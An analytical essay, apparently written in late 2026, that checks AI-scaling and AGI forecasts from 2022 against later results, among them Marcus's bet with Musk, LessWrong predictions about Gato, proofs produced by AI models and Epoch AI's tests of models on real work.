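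The warning about computing power was far off. According to an estimate in a manuscript Marcus was contributing to, mastering BIG-bench by scaling would take just over a quarter of the electricity the United States used in 2022, or roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours. A data centre drawing a full gigawatt all year uses less than 9 terawatt-hours, under 1% of that amount. By 2024 the best language models were scoring above 90% on a selection of BIG-bench's hardest tasks, on which human raters had averaged about 68%. The estimate was wrong because it extended a trend that better training and step-by-step reasoning changed.

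Marcus's example of a task that might not scale came from a study by Laura Ruis and colleagues. When someone answers the question "Did you leave fingerprints?" with "I wore gloves", people understand the answer as no. The best model got 80.6% of such cases right, and for most models size made little difference. Marcus thought that a permanent ceiling of 80% on even one task like this "might spell game over for scaling". Ruis and colleagues later tested GPT-4 on the same task, and it scored about 86% when it reasoned step by step, the same as the average person in their study. Models had passed the supposed ceiling in less than a year, though once again reasoning and better training contributed at least as much as size.

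### Marcus's challenge to Elon Musk

In spring 2022 Marcus also held that no AI was close to reading arbitrary text with comprehension or reasoning about arbitrary problems. This was true at the time, but it was not a forecast. On 30 May Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said he expected AGI by 2029. The next day Marcus made a forecast that could be checked, offering Musk a $100,000 bet against that date in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*.

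Marcus took AGI to mean a broad, adaptable intelligence at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. Shane Legg, who had helped to popularise the term, said he was happy with this definition. Because the definition is hard to test, Marcus added five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win the bet if AI managed at least three. In June 2024 Marcus clarified that a single system had to do all three, since three separate systems would not be general.

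| What AI "will not be able to" do in 2029 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "watch a movie and tell you accurately what is going on" | Within reach, but no agreed trial |
| "read a novel and reliably answer questions" about plot, character and motives | Within reach, but no agreed trial |
| "work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen" | Far from done |
| "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language | Doubtful, because of "bug-free" |
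| Turn "arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature" into a form a computer can check | Very nearly done |

By 3 June, the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others had joined the offer, and the stake had quickly risen to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer that day in Fortune, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. Musk had still not replied on 7 June.

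The proof test is the one Marcus looks most likely to lose. In November 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the Lean version was originally 17.4 million lines long and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. OpenAI had also used Astra to translate a proof by another of its models into Lean. These were new proofs, not arbitrary ones from the literature, and an older proof may depend on background that nobody has yet put into Lean. But a system that can formalise a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is unlikely to need three more years for most of the rest of the literature.

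Marcus's prediction that AI would fail the cooking test has held so far, since DeepMind's newest robot model could sweep rubbish into a dustpan only about half the time. Whether AI has passed the code test depends on how strictly one reads "bug-free". AI systems routinely write programs of more than 10,000 lines, and these contain bugs, but so do programs of that length written by professional programmers.

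The remaining tests are on films and novels, where the argument would be about the word "reliably". Marcus reused these two tests, along with those on code and proofs, in a list of ten for a later bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The bet runs to the end of 2027, and Brundage needs AI to pass eight of the ten to win. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had passed any of them. The Riemann proof came afterwards, so his count is probably out of date for one test. For the others, it partly reflects what judges have examined.

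If AI passes the proof test, Musk would need it to pass two of the remaining four, with three years to go. Marcus looked like the clear favourite in 2022 but no longer does. He was right about one shorter-term forecast in the letter, where he guaranteed that Tesla would not ship a car in 2022 or 2023 that could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions.

### Greene's centuries

In his reply to de Freitas on The Next Web, Greene feared that AGI was "decades more away — centuries, perhaps", and later settled on the early to middle 2100s. His forecast can't be shown to be wrong until AGI arrives, and people disagree about whether it has. After the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society pointed out that neither had named a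 definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Sullivan (2026) reported in *OpenAI diz que a era da AGI começou. Pesquisadores discordam* that researchers doubted whether Astra's test results proved that AGI had arrived.

Huang and Brockman both have a commercial interest in their claims about AGI. So do Legg, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, who opened their 2026 introduction to the DeepMind Institute with the words "As we near AGI". But even if AGI arrived twenty years later than they all suggest, Greene's prediction would still be too late by more than half a century.

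His reasoning has held up less well than his date. He argued that a general intelligence "could learn to do new things without prior training", and that nothing like Gato was heading towards this. ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to that ability, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of its levels. The test's environments are small and tidy compared with the world, and the organisation behind it warns that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Even so, the comparison to a games console with 600 stored games is hard to apply to an AI that can work out the aim and rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people.

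### Predictions about a larger Gato

On LessWrong, people had tried to predict what would happen if Gato and its training data were 10, 100 or 1,000 times larger. Multiplying both by *k* multiplies the training computation, about 3.7 × 10²¹ operations for Gato, by *k*²:

| Increase in both size and data | Operations needed | Language model of similar scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.7 × 10²³ | GPT-3 (2020), about 3 × 10²³ |
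| 100 times | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2023), about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 times | 3.7 × 10²⁷ | Several times more than the largest known models of 2025 |

The figure for GPT-4 is an outside estimate, because OpenAI did not publish one. The table shows that a Gato scaled up a hundredfold was affordable within about a year of the original paper. Nobody published such a model, which strongly supports the sceptic who had been 95% sure that nobody would, because of the training data. The sceptic was also 99.9% sure that nobody would build the thousandfold version, and predicted that any successor would have to get its data in some other way. Later agents did this by starting from models trained on the web.

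Most of the predictions about what larger versions of Gato could do cannot be scored, because those versions were never built. The sceptic gave a 50% chance that a version a thousand times larger could quickly learn almost any problem of the length it had trained on. Another participant's median estimate was that AGI would require about a thousandfold increase. The sceptic was also 80% confident that a tenfold Gato "wouldn't suck at the tasks". The closest test of that prediction is the Generalist Embodied Agent, which is about six times Gato's size. It did well with simulated robot arms but scored zero in more than half of its Atari games.

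A later LessWrong discussion, *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*, started from Hassabis's remark that DeepMind was already scaling Gato up. Its author expected the result by early 2023. One participant, evidently Kokotajlo, had suggested making numerical forecasts. He gave a 75% chance that Gato's successor would have between 5 and 50 billion parameters, a 70% chance that the paper would show transfer on most tasks, and a 90% chance that the model would still be worse than people at Atari games it had not trained on. The forecasts were sensible, but the scaled-up model never came out.

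One participant in that discussion also listed what a Gato-like model should be able to do within two years. The list was a good forecast of AI in general. It included programming at the level of the top 10% of competitors, which OpenAI's reasoning models had reached by the end of 2024. It also included solving some International Mathematical Olympiad problems, with a bronze medal more likely than gold, and DeepMind's mathematics systems had reached silver-medal standard by the same date. The participant expected models to read about 40,000 tokens at once, but Google's Gemini 1.5 could read a million by early 2024. The participant also expected models to learn new Atari games as fast as people do, which did not happen within the two years.

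The same forecast ruled out AI that could beat the best humans at mathematics or research. That held for the two years it covered but was false by the end of 2026. The forecast was wrong about the kind of system, since language models and specialised mathematics programs did these things and a scaled-up Gato did not. In 2023 another commenter expected "with a high level of confidence" that the larger Gato would be Gemini. This was partly right, because Gemini took over DeepMind's effort but began as a language model.

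The "subhuman AGI" essay predicted that no AI would pass a Turing test against a determined judge by 2032. That now looks doubtful. In a 2025 study by two researchers at the University of California, San Diego, people chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Microsoft AI considers the Turing test effectively passed. But the essay's prediction was about a judge with two hours and a list of tricks, who would be much harder to fool.

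### Famous theorems and ordinary office work

The evidence from 2026 is lopsided. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. It released a large batch of further results on 6 October, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. AI was also doing much of the work of building AI. In a securities filing reported by Infobae in October, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90% of the code the company added in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work.

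In November, however, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work. No model met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

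Systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis cannot write a satisfactory research report, which fits the way developers train them. A program can check a proof, so a model can practise on millions of problems and learn from the ones it gets right. No program can check a report this way, so a grader must judge whether the author noticed what mattered. GPT-6 Astra's other results show a similar split. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business work.

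Marcus (2026) made the sceptical case in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, the day after OpenAI's October release. He wrote that the new system "could be a legitimate step toward AGI", or it could be a clever combination of Lean and generated data "with no generality whatsoever". He thought outsiders could tell almost nothing because OpenAI had not disclosed the method, the failure rate or the training. His complaint about secrecy is fair, but "no generality whatsoever" goes too far. Companies use closely related models for programming, research and much else, and even 65% of a professional standard across varied research work shows considerable generality.

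These results make an earlier survey poor evidence about what scaling can do, although they have not proved it wrong. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the views of 475 AI researchers, of whom 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Sceptics have quoted the figure ever since. The majority view was reasonable for larger language models, whose limits GPT-4.5 had just shown. But reasoning models were only about six months old, and the question did not say whether they counted as a current approach. If they did, the majority was probably too confident. Few researchers in March 2025 expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within two years, and the system that produced one came largely from putting more computation into methods that already existed.

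### Where the parties stand now

Marcus thinks he won the argument, and soon after the NeurIPS conference of December 2025 he wrote in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that he had said scaling would never work, and "It didn't." As evidence, he said that the models still made things up and handled unusual cases badly, as he had predicted. He also said that prominent researchers were starting to agree with him, including Sutton, whose "Bitter Lesson" de Freitas had invoked and who voiced serious concerns about the current approach in a keynote at the conference. Customers were disappointed too, he said, citing an MIT study according to which 95% of companies saw little return from generative AI. He called for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbol manipulation, and for work on world models and causality.

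He makes a good case against his stated target, the idea that general intelligence would come simply from scaling large language models. The best reply is that the laboratories moved to a broader kind of scaling, which produced the results of 2026. Within a year of his declaring scaling dead, AI had settled problems that mathematicians had failed to settle for generations. Reasoning, one of the weaknesses he had said more data would not fix, improved most. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, that improvement came chiefly from reinforcement learning and longer thinking, not from the study of human cognition he had recommended. He can still point to Lean, and to reliability, where the Epoch AI results support him.

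His recent writing is more about money. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, published in November 2026, Marcus (2026) argued that training costs keep rising while competition holds prices down, and cited a reported cost of $10 billion for developing one family of Claude models. He conceded that he "didn't get *everything* right", but the error he named was not expecting high valuations to last as long as they had. Whether AI companies make a profit is a separate question from whether their methods lead to AGI, but progress that depends on more computation stops if nobody will pay for it.

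When LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds world models, he still said that larger language models would not reach human-level AI. In January 2022 he had told Lex Fridman that no language model, however powerful, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could explain this by the end of that year. His broader point has held up better, since robots still struggle with household tasks that a child can manage, and the best robot models were first trained on pictures as well as text. He had also declined to say how long the missing concepts would take to find, so he avoided the problem Greene had.

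De Freitas left DeepMind for Microsoft's AI division and does not seem to have published an assessment of his 2022 thread. He could reasonably claim that most of his list has held up, but Sutskever and Sutton, whom he had declared right, both now doubt that the approach he was defending is enough.
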